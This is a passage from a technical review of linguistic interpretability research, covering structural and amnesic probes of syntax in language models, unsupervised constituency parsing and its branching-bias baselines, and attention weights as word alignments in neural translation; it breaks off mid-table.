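The altered sentences may also contain less information about the tree. In "She eats pasta with forks", "forks" belongs with "eats", while in "She eats pasta with sauces", "sauces" belongs with "pasta". We can tell this only from the meaning of the words. After the replacement, both sentences might read "She frinks plim with drales", and even someone with perfect knowledge of the grammar could not recover both annotated trees. As in Garg's example of the noisier studies, some of the fall in score may therefore come from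 a lower maximum possible score. Scoring human readers on the altered sentences would help to show how much.

### The pull of nearby words

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the other correlate, nearness, in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They trained structural probes on BERT-large and two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They also trained a *polar probe*, which uses angles as well as distances to recover the direction and type of each link.

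On ordinary sentences, the probes missed more edges when the two words were farther apart or the head was deeper in the tree. For heads at depth 10, the probes did about as well as distances between the raw activations without a trained map. The predictability of the words made almost no difference.

Long links also tend to be deep, so Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences from templates to vary length and depth separately. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", moves the verb away from its subject without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

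In another template, deeper subjects are closer to their verbs. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent, while the shallowest, "mouse" and "moves", are at opposite ends of the sentence. The probes did better on the deep, close pair, so distance matters more than depth. Accuracy still fell as sentences grew deeper with the distance held constant ("The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"), though it recovered somewhat at the end of the sentence.

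The polar probe's most telling failures involve a distracting noun. In "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", which produced a wrong tree most of the time. It did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and worse still when the verb did not agree with its subject. People make similar mistakes, but a single phrase like "by the cat" does not usually confuse them.

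Still, the probes recovered far more dependency edges in ordinary sentences than a rule based on word position did, and more than the raw activations did. So although the nearness of words explains many of the probes' mistakes, it can't explain their overall success.

The probes were affected by whether a word exists but not by how predictable it is, probably because the two tests remove different information. "The giraffe signed the contract" has a surprising subject, but the model still represents "giraffe" as a noun and encodes what kinds of words accompany it. It has much less information about "plim". The probes can depend on this information without depending on how expected the word was. Pseudowords remove most of it, leaving the probes little besides word order, function words and endings, which may be why the structural probe's scores moved so close to those of baselines that ignore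 the words.

### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible reasons for the errors. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which biases the probe toward short links. The models may encode trees in a way that no linear map can recover without distortion, or they may encode the trees imperfectly.

Their comparisons suggest that both the probes and the activations contribute to the errors. The polar probe's accuracy falls more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. Both use the same activations, so at least some of the structural probe's bias towards nearby words must come from the probe itself. Distracting nouns caused somewhat less trouble in BERT than in Llama and Mistral. Llama and Mistral process text from left to right, so their activations for "mouse" can't reflect a verb that comes later, whereas BERT processes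 the whole sentence at once. That part of the problem therefore seems to lie in the activations.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues calculated a separate score for each of 42 kinds of link and found very large differences. The probe easily recovered links in fixed expressions and the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary ("was" in "was sold"). It did badly on links between clauses, such as the one from "forgot" to "burned" in "The cookies burned because I forgot them". Such clauses are about as common in the collection as passive auxiliaries, so rarity doesn't explain the difference.

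Distance was again a strong predictor, but so was the variety of words that serve as heads for a given kind of link. Vigneaux and colleagues measured that variety with an entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y).

Here p(x) is the fraction of heads that are the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. If a link has two equally frequent heads with a similarity of 0, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.9, H is only 0.07 bits, because the two words count as nearly the same.

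The average and spread of the distances (on a logarithmic scale) and this entropy together accounted for 74% of the variation in scores on BERT-base. Results were similar for four other models. With distances held equal, each additional bit of entropy was associated with a score about 8 points lower.

Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' representations of grammatical relations are not fully abstract. If "object of a verb" were a single abstract relation in the activations, it shouldn't matter much whether the verbs resemble each other. But one would also expect this result from a probe that has to fit one linear map to many kinds of heads. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and Vigneaux and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved that the models use the structure the probe finds.

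### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If models rely on trees of this kind, one might expect those with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are heavy" and "The keys to the cabinet is heavy". A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each cover 13 grammatical phenomena in total.

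They trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that rotates the activations and rescales each dimension, and a probe that predicts each word's head directly. They also trained a control probe on a task unrelated to sentence structure, predicting how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Any model with good activations might do well on both BLiMP and the syntax probes without one causing the other, and the control probe was meant to detect this.

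Across all of BLiMP, none of the syntax probes was a statistically significant predictor of accuracy. After adjustment for the number of predictors, UUAS explained about 5% of the variation for the structural probe and 3.5% for its variant, while the head probe's score explained none.

Only one of the 13 phenomena, agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to, showed a significant relationship, and only with two of the probes. The control probe also predicted one phenomenon, irregular word forms, though there was no obvious reason it should. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suspect that the isolated success of the syntax probes was a coincidence.

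They then looked at single edges in four difficult sets of pairs. For the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are heavy", only its link to "keys" should matter. In three of the four sets, the structural probe's success on the critical edge matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated coin tosses would match 50% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's answer depends on the structure the probe finds.

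The evidence is limited because the reference trees came from Stanza, an automatic parser, rather than from human annotators. A probe that copied Stanza's mistakes would score well, and errors in the trees would make any real relationship between UUAS and grammatical behaviour look weaker. Thirty-two models is also a small sample for detecting a modest correlation, and UUAS averages over many easy edges that have no bearing on a particular pair. The study shows that UUAS is a poor predictor of a model's grammatical behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues did not change any activations to test the separate question of whether any one model uses tree structure.

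### Editing the tree inside the model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a property from BERT-base's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they tested whether BERT could still predict words from the edited activations of its last layer.

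Deleting directions does damage whatever they contain. As a control, Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT's accuracy was about 94%. (This figure is so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.)

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
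| Type of dependency link | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that both dependency information and part of speech matter for predicting words. Their evidence for part of speech is good, but their evidence for dependencies is much weaker than the fall in accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1% suggests. Removing dependency information meant deleting 738 of the 768 directions in BERT-base's representation of each word, and deleting 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, the procedure deleted all 768 directions, and accuracy was 4.7%, the same as with random deletion.

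In another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered mostly or fully for part of speech, but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so here too the deletion had removed other information. The dependency labels also described types of link, such as subject or object, rather than the shape of the tree that the structural probe recovers.

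Amnesic probing adds to the evidence that models don't necessarily use information that is easy to decode from them. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy at reading a property from BERT had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions worsened when that property was removed.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited the tree instead of deleting it. They used sentences with two valid readings, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They kept a trained probe fixed and adjusted BERT's activations in small steps until the probe's output matched one of the two trees. They then ran BERT's remaining layers on the adjusted activations to predict the missing word.

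Edits made with probes for tree distance shifted the model's predictions in the direction expected from grammar. With the three-layer probe, the most complex of these, edits toward the tree for "were" significantly raised the probability of plural verbs when made in model layers 6 to 14, among others. The method also worked on 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". An adverb such as "immediately" fits the blank if the vet ran, and a word like "she" fits if the dog scratched the vet. Edits toward the first reading raised the probability of adverbs, and edits toward the second raised the probability of nouns and pronouns.

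This is much better evidence that the model uses the tree than a deletion is, because it predicts a particular change. But moving activations towards a tree may also change other things. An edit that groups "the boy and the dog" together might make the activations look more plural, which would favour "were" even if the model doesn't use the tree. That can't explain the second set of sentences, where the choice has nothing to do with singular or plural. A different correlate could explain the result in each set, but tree structure explains both.

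High probe scores did not guarantee that an edit would work. Probes for tree depth fitted BERT well, but editing with them had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues also tested a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. Its activations gave accurate trees, and the edits changed those trees as intended, but the model's answers barely differed depending on which tree the edit used. They suggest that this model may not use the syntactic information, but acknowledge that the result does not prove it.

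These experiments are compatible with the results on BLiMP. In BERT, a distance-based tree seems to influence how the model fills a gap, at least in these ambiguous sentences. But a model with a higher UUAS need not be better at grammar, since models can differ in how much they use the tree and in how well a linear map can recover it.

### Which tree is the right one?

All these scores take one style of annotation as correct, and linguists disagree about what a dependency tree should look like. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two schemes, Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). They illustrate the difference with "The dog has chased the cat from the room":

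| | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the sentence | chased | has |
| "Chased" links to | room | from |
| Head of "from the room" | room | from |

UD and SUD are both valid ways to annotate syntax. UD links content words directly to each other, which makes trees more similar across languages. SUD gives function words such as "has" and "from" a larger role.

Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes on both UD and SUD in 13 languages, using ELMo and a multilingual version of BERT. They combined the distance and depth probes to produce directed trees, and counted a link as correct only if its direction was right. On average, UD fitted BERT better by 3 points in layer 7 and by 4 points when the probe combined all the layers. In Italian and Japanese, the gap was more than 10 points in some layers. In Basque, Turkish and Finnish, UD had no such advantage, and SUD fitted better in some layers.

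UD's advantage over SUD may come from the probe rather than from the models having learned UD's view of grammar. SUD trees are usually taller, with longer paths from the root to the outermost words, and this difference in height closely tracked UD's advantage across languages (a correlation of 0.82). Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that structural probes do worse on deep links in general.

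Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on both schemes, adjusting BERT's weights, and the results support this reading. The parsers scored 89.9 on UD and 89.6 on SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. So SUD trees are no harder to learn, although they are harder to extract with a linear map.

Hewitt and Manning hoped to avoid some of these disputes by predicting distances instead of heads, so that a model could differ from the annotators on debatable points and still have roughly the right overall structure. But UUAS counts every such difference as an error. The probe is also trained on the same annotation scheme used to score it, which pulls it towards that scheme's conventions. If one probe can recover most of a UD tree from a model's activations and another can recover most of an SUD tree, we still don't know whether the model itself treats "chased" or "has"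 as the root.

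## Phrase structure from models never shown a tree

Structural probes learn from annotated trees, but another line of research uses no probe. The model learns from plain text, or from a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a fixed rule turns its internal numbers into a tree. Any match with the annotation must then come from what the model has learned, from the rule, or from the language, since in some languages a very crude tree often matches the annotation.

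### Phrases and bracketing scores

The trees here are *phrase-structure trees*. Dependency trees link words to words, while these group words into phrases, or *constituents*, and group those into larger ones:

((The dog) (chased (the cat)))

"Chased the cat" is a constituent because one can replace it with "did so" or give it as the answer to "What did the dog do?" Nothing similar works for "dog chased".

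The usual agreement score is *bracketing F1*. Precision P is the share of the model's constituents that are also in the annotation, recall R is the share of annotated constituents that the model found, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Most studies leave out single words and the whole sentence because the model can't get them wrong. This leaves three annotated constituents in the example: "the dog", "chased the cat" and "the cat".

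A *right-branching* tree splits off one word at a time from the left, as in (The (dog (chased (the cat)))). It contains two of the three annotated phrases, for an F1 of 67. The left-branching tree, ((((The dog) chased) the) cat), contains only "the dog" and scores 33. Neither tree requires any knowledge of the words. Right-branching does well in English because verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns; Japanese has the opposite order.

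The highest possible score is below 100 because these methods nearly always produce binary trees. Annotated phrases can have three or more parts, so the methods have to add groupings that the annotators didn't make.

### Good results with the wrong trees

Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, studied networks that choose a tree for each sentence and combine the words in the order the tree gives. These networks learned to choose trees only from the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One model, ST-Gumbel, repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair of words or phrases with the best score. The other, RL-SPINN, reads from left to right and learns by trial and error when to merge. For comparison, some networks learned to copy an automatic parser's trees, and others received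 random or balanced ones.

| Source of the trees | Task accuracy | F1 against Penn Treebank | F1 between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to copy a parser | 68.1 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Random | 68.0 | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| Balanced | 68.2 | 21.3 | 100 |

ST-Gumbel did best on the task, but its trees matched the annotation no better than random trees did. (A version without the layer that reads the surrounding words scored 22.8, slightly above chance.) ST-Gumbel's trees were only moderately consistent from run to run. RL-SPINN's were very consistent, but only because it had learned to branch left almost everywhere; they had an F1 of 95 against purely left-branching trees.

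ST-Gumbel joined the first two words in 77% of sentences, producing "constituents" such as "Kings frequently". Random trees joined them in about 50%. Agreement between runs can therefore reflect a shared quirk of the design.

The task put little pressure on the models to find good trees. Using random trees lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points compared with ST-Gumbel, and an ordinary LSTM, which uses no tree, reached 69.1.

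### Reading a tree from depth scores

Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, had more success with a model that predicts the next word. One component scores each word's *syntactic distance* from the word before, and a high score should mark the start of a large phrase. The scores control how far back the model looks when predicting, so it can learn them without seeing any trees. Later papers treat such scores as estimates of "syntactic depth".

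The rule for reading a tree is simple. Find the word with the highest score. The words before it form one constituent, and the word together with everything after it forms another, in which that word stands alone beside the rest. Then repeat this within each piece. Take these invented scores:

| The | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

"Chased" has the highest score, so the first step gives (The dog) and (chased (the cat)). The remaining pieces have two words each and can be split only one way, and the resulting tree matches the annotation. If "The" had scored 6, the rule would have split it off first and returned the right-branching tree.

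On the Penn Treebank's sentences of up to ten words, Shen and colleagues' model scored 70.0. Random trees scored 34.7, right-branching trees scored 61.7, and the ceiling was 88.1. The model closed 66% of the gap between random trees and the ceiling, but only 31% of the gap between right-branching trees and the ceiling.

*Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (Htut, Cho and Bowman, 2018) found that the original experiment had trained the model on the test sentences, though without their trees, and had also used test data for tuning. The result largely held once training and test data were separated. On full-length sentences the model scored 37.4, compared with 21.3 for random trees and 16.5 for right-branching trees.

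That last baseline is misleadingly low, probably because of punctuation. If "The dog chased the cat" ends with a full stop that counts as a word, every constituent of the right-branching tree includes the full stop, so none of them matches. Later studies that remove punctuation put the right-branching baseline at 39.5 on the same test set. Whether a model seems to beat the right-branching tree can therefore depend on whether researchers remove punctuation.

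### What the reading rule contributes

In *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (2019), Dyer, Melis and Blunsom applied the same rule to an ordinary LSTM. They took the scores from its forget gates, which control how much of its running summary it discards at each word. They compared this LSTM with the ON-LSTM, a variant designed to handle nested phrases.

| Model | Up to ten words | Full-length test set |
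|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, best layer | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers | 60.1 | 47.0 |

On full-length sentences the special design made almost no difference. Dyer and colleagues then showed that the rule itself has two defects.

First, it cannot produce some trees. Their example is ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). To separate "some trees" from the rest, "grow" must have the highest score. But it then also has the highest score within "grow branches leftwards", so the rule splits it off alone and can never group "grow branches". If aₙ is the number of trees the rule can produce for n words, then a₁ = a₂ = 1 and

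aₙ = 2aₙ₋₁ + Σₖ aₖ₋₁ aₙ₋ₖ, with k running from 3 to n − 1.

The first term counts the trees that split off the first or last word. The sum counts those that split at word k, with k − 1 words before it and n − k after it. (The paper's printed formula starts at k = 2, which counts some trees twice.)

| Words | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary trees | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 | 132 | 4,862 |
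| Trees the rule can produce | 2 | 5 | 13 | 35 | 97 | 2,327 |

Second, the rule favours right-branching trees, as the three-word sequence "a b c" shows. If "a" has the highest score, the result is (a (b c)). If "b" does, the rule splits the sequence into "a" and "b c", which gives the same tree. The result is ((a b) c) only if "c" has the highest score. With random scores, the right-branching tree is therefore twice as likely as the left-branching one.

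In English this raises the score. Dyer and colleagues simulated random scores and got an average F1 of 19.9 on the full-length test set, compared with 18.3 when all binary trees were equally likely and 16.8 with the bias reversed. So the bias alone adds only 1.6 points, too little to explain an F1 of 47. When they changed the rule to put the highest-scoring word in the left-hand piece, the LSTM's F1 fell from 47.0 to 33.8. Not all of that drop is due to bias, because if high scores mark the beginnings of phrases, this version also puts the boundaries one word too late.

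### English backwards

An easy way to test whether a method's score depends on branching direction is to reverse the words of every sentence, which turns a right-branching language into a left-branching one but otherwise leaves the constituents intact. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, trained language models on ordinary and reversed English and compared the F1 of several methods for extracting trees from them.

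One published method scored 26.1 on English and 15.4 on reversed English when given random numbers. With BERT, it scored 35.8 on English, the same as purely right-branching trees, and 19.5 on reversed English. Bias can also come from the input to the tree-building rule. An unbiased rule favoured right-branching trees by 7.3 points when given random attention weights that covered only the preceding words, as in models that read from left to right.

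Li and colleagues also found a combination that reads the tree from BERT's activations and has almost no branching bias. It scored 24.9 on English and 25.2 on reversed English, while random trees scored about 18.3 on both. Branching direction can't explain the gain of nearly seven points. The gain is small, but the models were trained on little text because training reversed models on huge collections was too expensive.

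### From English to Korean

Natural languages provide a similar test. In *Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences*, Tseng, Lai and Lee (2023) trained a parser on recorded speech. The parser learns by reconstructing a missing word from the others, and it can return any binary tree. The researchers gave it the true word boundaries at test time and took the reference trees from an automatic parser.

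| Trees | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Purely right-branching | 57.1 | 7.6 |
| Purely left-branching | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Learned parser, mean of five runs | 57.1 | 18.5 (± 9.0) |

In English, the learned parser ended up almost exactly at the right-branching baseline. Tseng and colleagues reply to the charge of built-in bias that nothing in their method encourages right-branching trees. They suggest that the parser learned each language's branching direction from the speech, citing the fact that three of the five Korean runs moved towards left-branching structures.

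The Korean result counts against a fixed preference for branching right, which would have given scores near 7.6 every time. But it's weak evidence that the parser learns the direction reliably, because the mean and spread are about the same as if three runs had scored 26 and the other two had produced right-branching trees. Even if the parser did learn the direction, it would have learned only one fact about the language, and its average of 18.5 is worse than branching left throughout. Tseng and colleagues also suggest that accurate word boundaries may be enough to parse speech well, but in English that is only because a right-branching tree requires nothing else.

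Some researchers openly supply the branching direction. Maveli and Cohen (2021), in *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision*, start from examples of word sequences that are probably not constituents. These are sentences with the last few words cut off for English, and with the first few cut off for Japanese. Their parser reached 63.1 on English, but its branching direction can't count as something it discovered.

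### Grammars learned from text

The strongest recent results come from models that learn an explicit grammar. A *probabilistic context-free grammar* is a list of rules such as "a phrase of type 12 consists of one of type 7 and one of type 31", each with a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities to make the observed sentences as likely as possible. A sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible trees. Such a grammar doesn't have the gaps that Dyer and colleagues found in the depth-score rule.

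*Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) tuned one such model on English and applied it to ten other languages with the same settings. The last column gives the share of the headroom above the better of the two branching baselines that the model recovers.

| Language | Right-branching | Left-branching | Learned grammar | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
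| English | 39.5 | 8.7 | 64.6 | 84.3 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 9.8 | 29.4 | 59.5 | 76.5 | 0.64 |
| German | 14.7 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 56.7 | 0.82 |
| Korean | 19.2 | 18.5 | 37.3 | 91.1 | 0.25 |

A preference for one branching direction can't produce high scores in both English and Japanese. The English score rose to 68.1 with a training signal based on a language model's paraphrases, which reveal word sequences that tend to stay together. The Korean row also shows that the better direction doesn't depend on the language alone. Left- and right-branching trees score about equally well here, but left-branching trees did far better on Tseng and colleagues' Korean sentences, which came from another source and were annotated automatically.

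A model's lead over trivial right-branching trees can still be small. Li, Corona and colleagues (2022), in *Re-evaluating the Need for Multimodal Signals in Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, gave a grammar access to a language model's activations. It scored 67.2 on image captions, compared with 51.0 for right-branching trees, but on one set of video captions it led by only 57.1 to 53.6. The reference trees again came from a parser, and the image-caption score averages only the best four of ten runs, chosen by F1 on separate captions.

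Fitting the text well does not guarantee the right trees either. Park and Kim (2024), in *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction*, proved this for a grammar that puts all words in one category. Such a grammar can shift probability from the rule "phrase, then word" to the rule "word, then phrase". This switches the direction of the trees but leaves the probability of every sentence, and so the training objective, unchanged. For realistic grammars with many categories, they trained 32 copies from different random starts and found almost no correlation between a copy's fit to the text and its F1. The outcome therefore depends partly on chance. In Yamaki and colleagues' comparison, an older grammar model averaged 29.2 on Japanese with a standard deviation of 21.9.

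The evidence shows that text without annotation contains enough information to recover many of the constituents that linguists mark, in languages that branch in different directions. It doesn't show that language models discover phrase structure by themselves. The best systems learn which words to group, but they don't have to learn that sentences form trees, because their designers built in binary trees and reusable phrase types. Emergent structure in the stricter sense would have to come from models without that design. The clearest evidence from such models is BERT's lead of about seven points over random trees, in English read forwards and backwards.

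## Attention and word alignment in machine translation

Researchers produced the trees in the previous section by applying rules to a model's internal numbers. Neural translation models seem to make this step unnecessary. As they translate, they compute a number for every pair of source word and translated word. A table of these numbers looks much like the tables in which people mark corresponding words.

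*Word alignment* means identifying which words correspond in a sentence and its translation. Li explains in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) that older, statistical translation systems depended on it because they built translations from matching words and phrases. Programs such as GIZA++ and fast-align infer alignments from large collections of translated sentences, without training on alignments made by hand.

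Neural translation models don't need alignments. An encoder turns each source word into a list of numbers, sᵢ, and a decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step the decoder gives every source word a weight

αᵢ = exp(score(h, sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(score(h, sⱼ)),

where h is the decoder's current state and the score is, in the simplest version, the sum of the products of the two lists' entries. These *attention weights* are positive and add up to 1. The decoder then uses the weighted average Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ to choose a word. If "maison" has a weight of 0.9 when the decoder writes "house", it is natural to read that as a link between the two.

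Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, who invented attention, encouraged readers to interpret it as word alignment. They called their paper *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, and Li counts more than 20 uses of "alignment" in it but only three of "attention". They designed the table of weights but gave the model no labels showing which words to link, so any match with human links emerged during training.

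### Scoring an alignment

Annotators are often unsure about a link. In "Je ne sais pas" and "I do not know", the links I–Je, know–sais and not–pas are clear. But "ne" is also part of the French negation, and "do" has no counterpart of its own, although one could attach it to "sais". Annotators can therefore mark a link as *sure* or only *possible*. Write S for the sure links, P for the sure and possible links together, and A for the links a model proposes. The *alignment error rate* is

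AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|),

where the bars count the links in a set. Suppose S contains the three clear links and P adds not–ne and do–sais.

| Proposed links | Number proposed | Of these, in S | Of these, in P | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three sure links | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All five links in P | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| The three sure links and do–ne | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.14 |
| I–Je, know–sais, not–ne | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |

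Any proposal that contains all the sure links and nothing outside P gets a perfect score. Two aligners can disagree about "do" and both be right, so the reference doesn't force a decision the annotators couldn't make. But the score then depends on how freely they used "possible". If they had marked all five links as sure, the proposal in the first row would have an AER of 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. (Without possible links, AER is simply 1 − F1, with F1 defined as for phrases.)

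Real test sets differ a lot in their share of links that are only possible. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, report that 13,400 of the 17,438 links in an English–French set are only possible, while a Romanian–English set has none. They argue that the English–French set favours GIZA++, which proposed about 20,200 links there, compared with 26,400 for their own method. An aligner is not penalised for leaving out possible links, but proposing more links risks adding wrong ones.

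### Early matches, and a displaced one

In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) were the first to score attention against human word alignments across a whole test set, 508 English–German sentence pairs. They made their models produce the reference translation and linked each translated word to the source word with the highest attention weight. The alignment error rate was between 0.34 and 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the Berkeley Aligner, a statistical program.

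An error rate of 0.34 was a good result for a method that can propose only one link per translated word. But one of the models that achieved it could attend only to a window of source words, positioned by assuming that the two sentences have roughly the same word order. Some of its agreement with the annotation may come from that assumption. Combining eight models improved the translations, but the alignments were no better than this single model's.

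*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared attention with the output of the automatic aligner fast-align rather than with human links. The source word with the most attention matched fast-align's choice 72.5% to 78.0% of the time for translation between English and Czech or Russian, in both directions, and from English to German, but only 14.9% of the time from German to English. In the paper's example of this mismatch, every link was off by one position, yet the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles found a similar divergence with other training data and knew of no intuitive explanation.

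Shifting a model's links by one word can greatly increase its AER. Suppose a model links "I" to "Je", "do" to "sais", "not" to "pas" and "know" to "sais". All four links are in P, and the AER is 0. If the links instead appear one English word late, "do" goes with "Je", "not" with "sais" and "know" with "pas". With "I" still linked to "Je", the AER is 0.71. Weights that contain a nearly perfect alignment can therefore have very low agreement with the human annotation.

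### Attention away from the aligned word

In other cases attention is spread out instead of displaced. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) measured how much attention falls on the words annotators had linked. It used the same 508 sentence pairs but translated from German to English.

| Word being written | Share of attention on aligned words |
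|---|---|
| Number | 73% |
| Noun | 68% |
| Adjective | 66% |
| Verb | 49% |
| Pronoun | 45% |
| Particle, such as "off" | 36% |
| All words | 54% |

Verbs and nouns have almost the same number of aligned words, 1.2 and 1.1 on average, so this can't explain why attention matched the human links less closely for verbs. Despite the weaker match, the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. For verbs, how closely attention followed the human links also correlated little with how well the model predicted the word.

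Attending to words other than the aligned one can be useful because a word's translation depends on its context. The German verb "läuft" becomes "runs" when the subject is a dog and "is showing" when it is a film. Koehn and Knowles suggest that attention to a verb's subject and object may help choose the right translation. Ghader and Monz found that when the model generated a verb, 9% of the attention outside the aligned words went to subjects, 9% to objects, 9% to auxiliary verbs and 16% to adverbs, including negation.

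Ghader and Monz conclude that attention to these other words is necessary for translating verbs, but their correlations don't establish that. The English words already written may make a verb easy to predict, whatever the attention weights are. Another 14% of the attention outside the aligned words went to punctuation, which is unlikely to help the model choose a verb. The encoder also mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's representation, so a decoder that attends only to "läuft" may still receive information about the film.

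### Alignments that the average hides

The models discussed so far had one set of attention weights per translated word. Transformers have several layers, each with several *heads* that compute their own weights, so there are many sets to choose from. Zenkel and colleagues first averaged them all. For German–English, the error rate was 66.5% in one direction and 57.0% in the other, and merging the links from both directions lowered it to 50.9%. In an example they plotted, most of the attention was on the sentence's final punctuation mark.

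They then added an *alignment layer* to the trained translation model. This layer also predicts the next translated word, but only from a weighted average of the numbers that represent the source words, so it predicts well only if its weights favour useful source words. They trained the layer on ordinary translated sentences without alignment labels and left the translation model unchanged. The table gives error rates in percent, after merging the alignments from both translation directions.

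| Source of the links | German–English | English–French | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all attention weights | 50.9 | 31.4 | 39.8 |
| Alignment layer | 27.1 | 15.2 | 32.8 |
| Alignment layer, adjusted to the known translation | 21.2 | 10.0 | 27.6 |
| GIZA++ | 21.4 | 5.9 | 27.9 |

A decoder computes its weights before it produces a word, while an annotator can see the word and look for its source. To compensate, Zenkel and colleagues made the adjustment in the third row, changing the layer's weights in a few small steps to make the known word more probable. When they started from random weights instead of the layer's own, the German–English error rate was 61.3%, so the adjustment can't find an alignment by itself.

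A translation model may contain information about which words correspond even when its averaged attention weights give poor alignments. But the success of the alignment layer doesn't show that the model had already worked out the alignment, because the layer, like a powerful probe, may have learned part of the task itself. It was trained on the same translated sentences from which GIZA++ learns good alignments without a neural model. Even a version that averaged the encoder's initial word vectors, which contain no information about the rest of the source sentence, had an error rate of only 31.4%. Training the same layer on a translation model with random weights would help show how much the trained model contributes.

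In *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2020), an improved layer had an error rate of 16.3% on German–English, compared with 18.7% for GIZA++. The translation model was again unchanged. Part of the improvement came from rewarding the layer for linking neighbouring words to neighbouring words, which lowered the error rate in one direction from 34.2% to 27.8%. Human alignments often have this pattern, so some of the agreement with them came from the alignment method rather than the translation model.

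Comparisons with GIZA++ also need care because its error rate on this German–English test set differs between studies. It is 31% in Ghader and Monz's experiment, 21.4% in the 2019 study and 18.7% in the 2020 one. In the 2020 study, splitting words into smaller pieces before running GIZA++ alone lowered the rate from 21.4% to 18.7%.

### Reading the weights one step later

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* that a Transformer's attention weights contain a good alignment. They added nothing to the model and changed only when and where they read the weights.

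To write "know", the decoder takes the previous word, "not", as its input. The usual method assigns the weights at this step to "know", the output. Chen and colleagues assigned them to "not", and took the weights for "know" from the next step, when "know" had become the input. In the lower layers, the decoder's state has more to do with the word it has just received than with the one it is about to write. These are the error rates for each layer with this reading:

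| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
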